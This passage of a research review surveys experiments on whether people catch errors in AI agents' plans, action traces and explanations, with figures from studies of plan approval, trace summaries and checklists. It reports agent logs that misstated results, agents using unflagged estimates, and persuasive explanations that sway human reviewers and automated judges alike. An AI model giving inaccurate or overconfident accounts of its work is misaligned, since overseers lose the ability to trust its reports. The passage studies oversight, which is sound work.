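Several other robot studies measure trust or satisfaction but don't count the mistakes people catch. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help immediately. Trust initially fell about equally with and without an explanation, but recovered better with one. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), a survey of 30 students and faculty, trust and understanding rose when a mobile robot explained its movements. Both studies compare an explanation with none, so neither tests the effect of a longer explanation.

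Studies that varied the content of explanations mostly used the same measures. In *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more when it gave the reasoning behind a problem and its repair than when it named only the type of problem. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that trust rose with satisfaction for all three kinds of explanation it compared, so a trust score may partly measure whether people like the explanation.

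In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study that recorded people's decisions, a family healthcare robot gave a time for taking medicine that contradicted the person's memory. The robot's level of transparency was not associated with people's trust or with whether they followed it. Their choice was associated with whom they blamed for the mismatch. Of the 63 people who blamed themselves, 55 followed the robot, compared with 16 of the 35 who blamed the robot.

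Only Wang and colleagues tested several levels of detail with a robot that gave wrong advice, and they changed the messages' content as well as their length. None of these researchers lengthened an explanation without adding information and then counted how many of the robot's mistakes people caught.

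## Experiments on the plans and action records of language model agents

Users of a language model agent can look for mistakes in its plan before it acts and in its action trace afterwards. The action trace is a step-by-step record of what the agent did, often with a stated reason for each step. An agent can make a bad plan or carry out a good one badly, and text that exposes the first kind of mistake may hide the second.

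### Approving a plan before the agent acts

The experiment by He and colleagues used six everyday tasks, including the credit card payment with no card number. The plans for two currency trades, the card payment and a television repair were flawed, while those for setting alarms, booking flights and organizing a trip to Japan were sound. One group of people could only watch, a second could edit the plan, a third could step in while the agent carried it out, and a fourth could do both.

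At the planning stage, each person said yes or no when asked if they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows how often that answer matched the researchers' score for the plan. For a sound plan, this is the share of people who trusted it, and for a flawed plan that nobody could edit, it is the share who distrusted it (the error detection rate). When people could edit the plan, the researchers scored the edited version.

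| Task | Watched only | Could step in during execution | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades (flawed plan) | 11% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Card payment (flawed plan) | 21% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| Television repair (flawed plan) | 10% | 3% | 10% | 7% |
| Alarms (sound plan) | 94% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Flights (sound plan) | 87% | 84% | 90% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 81% | 81% | 85% | 75% |

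Between 3% and 27% of people had trust that matched a plan's quality when the plan was flawed, compared with 75% to 97% when it was sound. The figures for sound plans are high because people trusted most plans, not because they judged them well. In the two groups that could not edit, people trusted 87% of both the sound and the flawed plans, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about zero and a strong bias toward acceptance (c of about −1.1).

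Letting people edit the plans did not improve this. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The currency plan needed one main step split in two, but with editing its average score rose only from 2.0 to about 2.35, and the share of runs that ended correctly rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. People also damaged plans that needed no changes. The alarm task ended correctly in 89% to 95% of runs when people could not edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when they could. Editing made people less confident at the planning stage and increased their mental effort and frustration, but had no significant effect on their questionnaire ratings of trust.

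The experiment varied how involved people were but not how detailed the plans were. Every plan had more than ten steps, counting sub-steps, so the results show how badly people judged detailed plans but not whether they would have judged shorter ones better. Participants disagreed about the detail. One called it "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way," while another thought the numbered steps left less room for errors. The second comment fits the idea that people treat orderly detail as a sign of competence.

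The flaws were also hard to see in the text. The currency plan listed both trades, with sub-steps for each, so it looked complete to anyone who forgot the tutorial's rule of one action per main step. The gap in the card plan was visible only to readers who knew what the payment tool needed. More sub-steps of the same kind would have exposed neither flaw. He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step. This would have exposed the first flaw, because the plan had two trades but only one action.

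Two features of the study make the figures harder to interpret. People earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for judging accurately whether to trust a plan. The flawed plans also all belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious. Across the tasks, trust in the plan did fall somewhat as perceived risk rose (a rank correlation of −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it was almost unrelated to the plan's quality (0.06).

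As with the card payment, the plan scores did not always match the results. The plan for the trip to Japan had a perfect score, but only 6% of unsupervised runs ended correctly. It included a step asking the user to choose an itinerary, but in those runs the agent chose one itself, usually the wrong one. Nobody could have learned this from the plan. The currency task is the clearest case, because its plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

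The currency task also shows that some mistakes are easier to see after the agent has acted. Among people who only watched, 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. The request was for two trades and the agent made one, so a reader could find the error by counting. The verifiability account predicts this rise in distrust, although about half of the group still missed the error.

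### Repairing a flawed plan

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people plans that could contain planted errors and asked them to repair the plans and produce correct answers. The plans were for answering questions such as how far apart two basketball award winners were born and how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each plan appeared as a diagram, with boxes for the subtasks and arrows for the information passing between them. Participants could open any box to see its inputs, outputs and execution log.

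The experiment compared two sets of editing tools, and everyone used both. With the basic set, people could comment on the whole plan or change boxes and arrows by hand. The richer set also let them comment on a selected part or have a language model merge and split steps. People reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the richer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The richer tools made editing by hand feel less demanding, but tasks took about as long with either set.

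The researchers scored the final answers and checked whether each plan contained the essential steps, but did not count how many planted errors people found. A wrong answer could therefore come from a missed error, a bad repair or a failed web search. The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, averaging 2.8 to 2.9 out of 3, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. The remaining mistakes were probably in details such as a formula or a retrieved fact, which a reader can easily miss when checking only that every step is present.

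The researchers also report that trust rose while checking declined. Participants often checked intermediate results early in a session, but later, as they tired, they accepted results that merely looked plausible. The researchers base the decline on observation and give no counts. The evidence that trust rose is weaker still. It compares an average rating of 3.62 out of 7 for trust in information from language models generally with 5.54 for trust in the software's merging and splitting of steps, and a participant could give both ratings without any change in trust.

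When a model repairs a plan, people have to check the new plan too. In a separate benchmark, He, Kim and colleagues gave a model broken plans and exact instructions for correcting them. On arithmetic problems, 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% did when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. People may be tempted to skip the second check, as the researchers suspected in the experiment with the ball-moving robot.

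Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Of the 200 plans requested from each model, 67 from GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model used by the agent in the currency and card tasks) were faulty or unreadable, compared with 28 from GPT-4o-mini and five from GPT-5-mini. This makes each plan safer to approve, but it also gives people less reason to check, since careful reading helps much less when one plan in forty is bad than when one in three is.

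### Hearing the steps while the agent works

Some agents describe their steps while they work. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use a voice assistant in a car mock-up. The assistant could, for example, find a contact's address in an email, start navigation and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version acknowledged the request and stayed silent until it had the final answer. The other announced its planned steps and interim results in speech and on a screen. Each person tried both versions, sometimes while also keeping a simulated car in its lane.

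People trusted the assistant more when it announced its steps. The average difference between a person's two trust ratings was 0.38 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 65% of people trusted that version more. The effect on perceived speed was much larger (1.01, or about 84% of people). People also found the experience better and the task slightly less demanding.

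The researchers measured perceived speed, user experience, task load and trust, but not whether people noticed mistakes. The silent version also ended with a comprehensive answer, so the versions differed at least as much in when people heard the information as in how much they heard. Interim results could help people catch errors, since a driver who hears the wrong contact's name can object before the assistant starts navigation. To test this, an experiment would have to make the assistant sometimes pick the wrong contact.

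In interviews, participants wanted a new assistant to give plenty of detail at first, less as it proved reliable, and more again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This would reduce needless talk, but it would work only if the assistant could tell which requests were risky. Even a routine request can involve a false assumption, such as an outdated address.

### Checking the record of a finished task

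People often want to leave an agent working and return when it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can find the agent's mistakes afterward. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that can operate a web browser. Its display shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

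In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

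Small mistakes got through even when participants had the full trace. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right total. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

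Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or poorly organized. Four said they checked only when something in the final answer looked wrong. That saves time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks as believable as a real one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a shorter record would have helped. Some wrong results also reflect the agent's limits, since people who noticed a problem could not always get the agent to fix it.

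### Three shorter versions of the record

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarize a trace. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A short text had citations linking its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark next to each one met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

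Participants looked at finished tasks and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge from the information given. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
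| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Four were reassured by the presence of evidence, including one who said the summary had support for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had overlooked some of the screenshots.

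Judging an answer by the process behind it is sensible up to a point, because a good process makes a right answer more likely. Participants also caught mistakes this way. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, which the question required. But an outline of the process can reveal only a missing or misguided step. It looks the same whether the agent read the right page correctly or misread it. A reader who approves the outline has checked the plan but not how the agent carried it out, and the trip to Japan shows how much the two can differ.

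The list of requirements and assumptions directed attention to the answer instead. It also showed which information the agent had failed to find. One participant said the other two summaries gave an impression of confidence with little reason for it. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so part of the list's advantage may come from the extra reading it prompted.

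These results are too weak to rank the summaries. Each summary came with different questions, so its score also depends on how hard they were. The flowchart's questions included one about a link to a dog genome file, while the requirements list's included searches for nearby gyms. The researchers also decided during the study to accept "insufficient information" as a response for some tasks. That response counted as a catch for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. Even without these problems, a gap as large as 9 versus 15 catches out of 23 would arise by chance about one time in seven if all the judgments were independent.

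On average, participants liked the original display least of the four. But the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the original first, because of its level of detail, and the flowchart last. The study did not test their accuracy with the original display alone, so we don't know whether they were right.

### A checklist added to the full record

The third study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, did make that comparison. They built an interface that kept the full trace and added a short summary, highlighted passages, links to the websites, and the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on one led to the relevant part of the trace.

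Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the plain trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced which questions appeared with which interface, which removes the main weakness of the second study. People had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
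|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgments correct | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy comes from two of 48 judgments, both about correct answers. People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the plain trace. Loft's group found a similar pattern with uncrewed vehicles.

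The new interface changed people's confidence more than their accuracy. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 with the plain trace and 4.8 with the new interface. With the plain trace, people were much less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a company could have had a second person check every approval with a low confidence rating. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so that check would no longer pick out the errors.

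The check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met received a green check mark. The labels on the vehicle display in the 2024 experiment had the same problem. One participant said the check marks made the system seem completely certain. Another accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, which extends the earlier argument about a reasonable process to a longer list of items.

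People also tended to check the easy parts. Nine of the 12 verified parts with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and some compared the screenshots with the text, while missing errors in another part of the process. Each successful check may have made them more confident in the whole answer, although it covered only one part.

The study has so few judgments that it can't rule out a real improvement or a real decline in error detection. The estimated change in accuracy is 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. For the rise in confidence when people missed errors, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost zero. That comparison also uses only 11 judgments per interface, and people may have missed different errors with each interface. The faster error detection is also uncertain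 because its interval includes zero. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 54% to 70% would take roughly 140 judgments of wrong answers per interface, about six times as many as this study had.

The study may have understated the new interface's value. Because participants could use the web, many did the task themselves, which would make the two interfaces look more alike. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. In practice, people may choose between glancing at a checklist and not checking at all, and the study did not test that choice. Participants also knew their job was to find wrong answers, and they saw far more of them than most users would.

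Better links to the trace also can't help users find something the trace doesn't contain. Asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts when they joined, the agent named one person, although three qualified. The answer was wrong even if every statement about that person was true and well supported. Every participant said the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. Users face the same difficulty with silent defects in software written by coding agents, where no error message appears when something is missing.

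A list of assumptions can partly make up for this by naming choices the agent made without asking. Participants valued the list, and two in the second study used it to find errors. But displaying assumptions may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people answer questions about a plan's assumptions, whereas participants in the third study could give a verdict without responding to them. Several participants said they would find the list more useful in their own work, where they would know which assumptions were wrong.

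## Experiments on explanations of language model answers

An agent's plan is hard to separate from its explanation, because the listed steps serve as both. With exam and trivia questions, an experimenter can keep the answer the same, change only the text around it, and know beforehand whether the answer is wrong. Researchers have run many such experiments and counted how many wrong answers people accept.

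This worry predates chatbots. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Explanations in that line of research typically highlighted inputs or gave a score for each factor. A language model instead writes fluent prose, and on request it will write a justification for almost any answer.

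### Five versions of the same exam answer

Palod and colleagues took their problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to four problems that everyone saw and four drawn at random. A separate group of 25 people saw each of the five versions. The summaries and one-sided defenses could be up to 250 words long, and the version with arguments for and against could be up to 500, with 250 for each side.

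In the table, d′ and c follow from the two acceptance rates. False trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
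| One-sided defense | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and every kind of explanation raised d′, the measure of that ability. Palod and colleagues judge the explanations more harshly. They call traces and one-sided defenses "persuasive but not informative" and say that only arguments both for and against the answer really improved people's judgment.

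The figures for the trace don't fit that description. People who read it accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, about the same as people who read nothing, and many more of the right ones. If the trace had only persuaded people, both rates should have risen. The summary also moved both rates the right way, though by less than the arguments for and against. The description fits the one-sided defense better, because its readers accepted the most wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers rose by more than their acceptance of wrong ones.

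Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so two versions have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the gains in accepting right answers, with the trace and with the one-sided defense, are about that large. The arguments for and against look best because people accepted fewer wrong answers with them, but that drop is seven points, and confirming a drop of that size would take around 180 people per version. The gaps of about 0.4 in d′ are also smaller than their margin of error, which is about 0.5.

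False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% to 41.9% with the trace, although people caught no more wrong answers, because they accepted more right ones. This measure is useful for deciding how far to rely on an approval, but it doesn't measure error detection or stated trust. Palod and colleagues also collected trust ratings, but they based their conclusions on what people accepted.

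### Who could use the explanations

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
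| Reasoning trace | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |
| One-sided defense | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
| Arguments for and against | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation, as one would expect, but they made few judgments, so their percentages could easily shift. The arguments for and against helped most among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among people who could not solve it, the trace was slightly ahead on both measures. The one-sided defense helped them little, and their false trust was as high as with no explanation. This fits the verifiability argument that a defense is useful only to a reader who can test it.

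Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided defenses and 57% of the traces. The defenses should have scored lower than the traces, because a different model wrote them from only the question and the answer.

People accepted a wrong answer in 43 of 51 cases when they found its trace helpful, and in 11 of 49 when they found it unhelpful (counts derived from the paper's percentages). They rated the trace after deciding, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. But people may also take a muddled trace as a warning, which a tidy defense of the answer would remove.

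### Longer text and surer readers

The best-known result on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, for 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions each. In the main experiment on length, 179 people saw answers in three lengths, each with three degrees of certainty. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure."

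People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare answers. Long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers (a d′ of roughly 0.14 and 0.25), and the data favored no difference over a real one by about four to one.

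The models wrote the longer versions with no limit on length, so these contained more reasons as well as more words, and the extra reasons didn't help either. However, the certainty of the opening phrase was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right, so "I am sure" often introduced a doubtful answer. This probably lowered discrimination at every length.

The probability that a model assigned internally to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did when reading its ordinary explanations (AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60). When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people told right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. They selected these judgments from existing data, so the finding still needs to be tested in a proper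 experiment.

Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people choose better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone reviewing a plan is in a better position, because they can stop a doubtful plan without knowing how to fix it.

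Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found instead that people caught the most errors in outputs of medium length. They had 24 professionals judge 15 outputs on a critical thinking test, each consisting of an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the outputs, the researchers changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short outputs, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They accepted 72% to 81% of the correct outputs. These figures give a d′ of about −0.1 for short outputs, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones.

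Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 outputs into thirds by word count instead of writing each output in three lengths. Each length therefore had only two or three wrong outputs, and one easy-to-spot error could produce the whole peak at medium length. A medium length may still be best, since a short analysis gives the reader little to compare with the conclusion and a long one is tiring.

Companies also use language models to check other models' answers, and explanations affect these checkers too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 of them. Plausible explanations made most of the models more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change, on average, in how well they told the two apart. Text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made them slightly stricter (a change in c of +0.08), and explanations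 that did not match the item made them much stricter (+0.95). The effect therefore depended on the content of the text. Adding an automatic checker may not protect a user from a convincing explanation, since the same explanation can sway both.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested explanations alongside links to sources that let readers check them. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate Theta was or whether any answer was right. Each person saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered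 correctly.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 5.61 |

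The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions, since the wrong answer usually sounded more likely. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about five, which was mainly a shift in c. They also made people feel less need to ask more. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question after a bare answer, and 28% did after an explanation. People rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

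Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. They mostly contained accurate information even when the answer was wrong, so they could contradict it. People who didn't open the links missed most of this benefit, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, and even they usually answered wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%.

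Explanations can also reveal errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

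### Arguing both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested showing people arguments for and against before Palod and colleagues did. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 people judged whether claims about topics in Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. People saw the claims alone or with Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

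The table shows how often people's judgments matched ChatGPT's verdict, though not every group saw that verdict. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from group averages.

| What people saw | Matched a right verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
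| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Explanations that argued both sides greatly reduced overreliance, but d′ was nearly the same as with one-sided explanations. People became less inclined to accept ChatGPT's verdicts, so they caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Results were similar in Palod and colleagues' study, where d′ was 0.44 for the one-sided defense and 0.54 for both sides, and c changed more than d′.

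Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is wrong. In Si and colleagues' study, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points when the model's verdict was right and raised it by 21 points when the verdict was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two-sided explanations are better overall only when the model is wrong more than about 40% of the time. For a more reliable model, they would be justified only if missing an error were much worse than rejecting a correct answer, which may well be true of a planner that moves money or drives a vehicle.

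Participants' comments suggest why the method sometimes works. In about 42% of cases, they compared the strength of the two sides. In another 27%, both sides supported the same answer because ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong one. In other cases, ChatGPT did support the wrong answer. When asked to support a false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, it simply stated that he did, although he ranked fifth.

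Showing people an alternative answer without choosing between the two does not always help either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They did much better when the model was right but did not improve significantly when it was wrong.

The Wikipedia passages helped people about as much as any other aid, but took them 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation. Many users would choose the faster option, and they would be right to when the claims are easy and the model is accurate.

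### What carries over to plans

Some of these experiments resemble judging plans because people had to find a faulty step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people worked solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and planted an error in one step of some of them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported errors in 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26%) than plain step-by-step reasoning (22%).

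The difference in false alarms is probably only two against five, but the difference in located errors is large. One possible reason is that a plan followed by its execution mentions each step twice, so readers must decide where the mistake began. The formats also differed in length and wording. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a format by how organized it looks. It also limits what we can conclude from *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), which split reasoning into self-contained steps that readers can check one at a time. People found that format more useful and easier to use, but this doesn't show whether they catch more errors with it.

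People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them with real plans, too. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered questions about changing a step, the kind rated more helpful, overrelied the most. They differed significantly only from people who answered questions about assumptions, so the study gives weak evidence that assumption questions are better than no questions.

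How often people catch an error also depends on its kind, and the hardest kind to see, a missing step, is common in plans. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgment by a model about a picture and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. People flagged an error in 69% of the reasoning chains that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. The plan to pay a credit card without the card number has this last flaw. People also flagged 16% of the sound chains. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors but did not change their trust ratings.

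A high school graduate in these experiments can't check a hard physics answer, but a person reading a plan may know the building, the budget or the people involved. Explanations should therefore help more with plans than with exam answers if the reader knows something relevant, but not otherwise.

Plans also have no equivalent of the bare answer that these experiments used for comparison. Without its explanation, an answer is just a word or a number, but a plan still has its steps, which are already detailed and may already persuade people. The experiments mostly measured the gain from adding a first explanation, which is little evidence of the gain from making a ten-step plan longer.

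Arguments against a plan could also be too generic to help people find its errors. In Palod and colleagues' example, the case against a correct answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might make with such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong. A planner asked to criticize its own route could produce a similar list. If its map shows a door as open when staff have locked it, a warning that "conditions may have changed" would apply equally to every route it proposes.

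## How people check agents in everyday work

Experimenters pay participants to judge what they see, and most participants know that some of it will be wrong. Someone using an agent at work has a deadline, no bonus for catching errors and little idea how many there are. Interviews and usage logs can show whether people still check under those conditions. Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools record how they use them.

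### What developers do before, during and after a task

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 16 used agents several times a week or more. They described four kinds of oversight:

- Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete or a file of standing instructions.
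- Co-planning means drafting a plan with the agent, splitting the work into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial bit of code oneself.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review means reading the changed code, running tests and asking for repairs.

The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the neat division owes something to the questions.

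Developers read plans most closely while still drafting them. They asked the agent why it had proposed two classes or a certain folder layout, and sent the plan back with more specific instructions. They thought this was worth the time because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code. This review mattered most when a problem had several solutions and the developer wanted a particular one.

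Few of the developers watched agents work, perhaps because they had split the work into tasks that finished quickly. How carefully they reviewed the result depended on what the code was for. One developer read every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. This difference is roughly what the cost-benefit account of checking predicts.

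### Rules of thumb instead of full review

Reviewing everything took too long, so the developers relied on shortcuts. Several assumed that if the plan looked good, the code was good too. One said, "I just look at the plan," and did not follow what the agent did between the plan and the code.

Others relied on tests, accepting code that passed and reading only what failed. Several developers pointed out that test results are easier to check than code but only as reliable as the tests, which the agent may also have written. A third shortcut was skimming the agent's summary, its stated reasons or the names of the functions it had added. One developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through its changes, which gives a reviewer an overview but comes from the same agent that wrote the code.

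Finally, people trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One person had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This person read the code, as careful oversight seems to require, but lacked the knowledge to recognize a mistake.

Interviews can show that these habits exist but not how many errors they let through. The participants were also experienced, worked at mostly well-funded companies and gave agents fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on more of the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (the code a developer saves to the project) rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in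 recent months.

### How often users reject a plan

The most direct figure on plan approval comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts, which are requests to run a particular command.

Developers therefore do not approve every plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of them, flawed or not. A higher rejection rate among developers is unsurprising, since they know their own projects and sending a plan back takes them little effort. But the two figures measure different things, because a developer may reject a sound plan after changing their mind or to add a detail.

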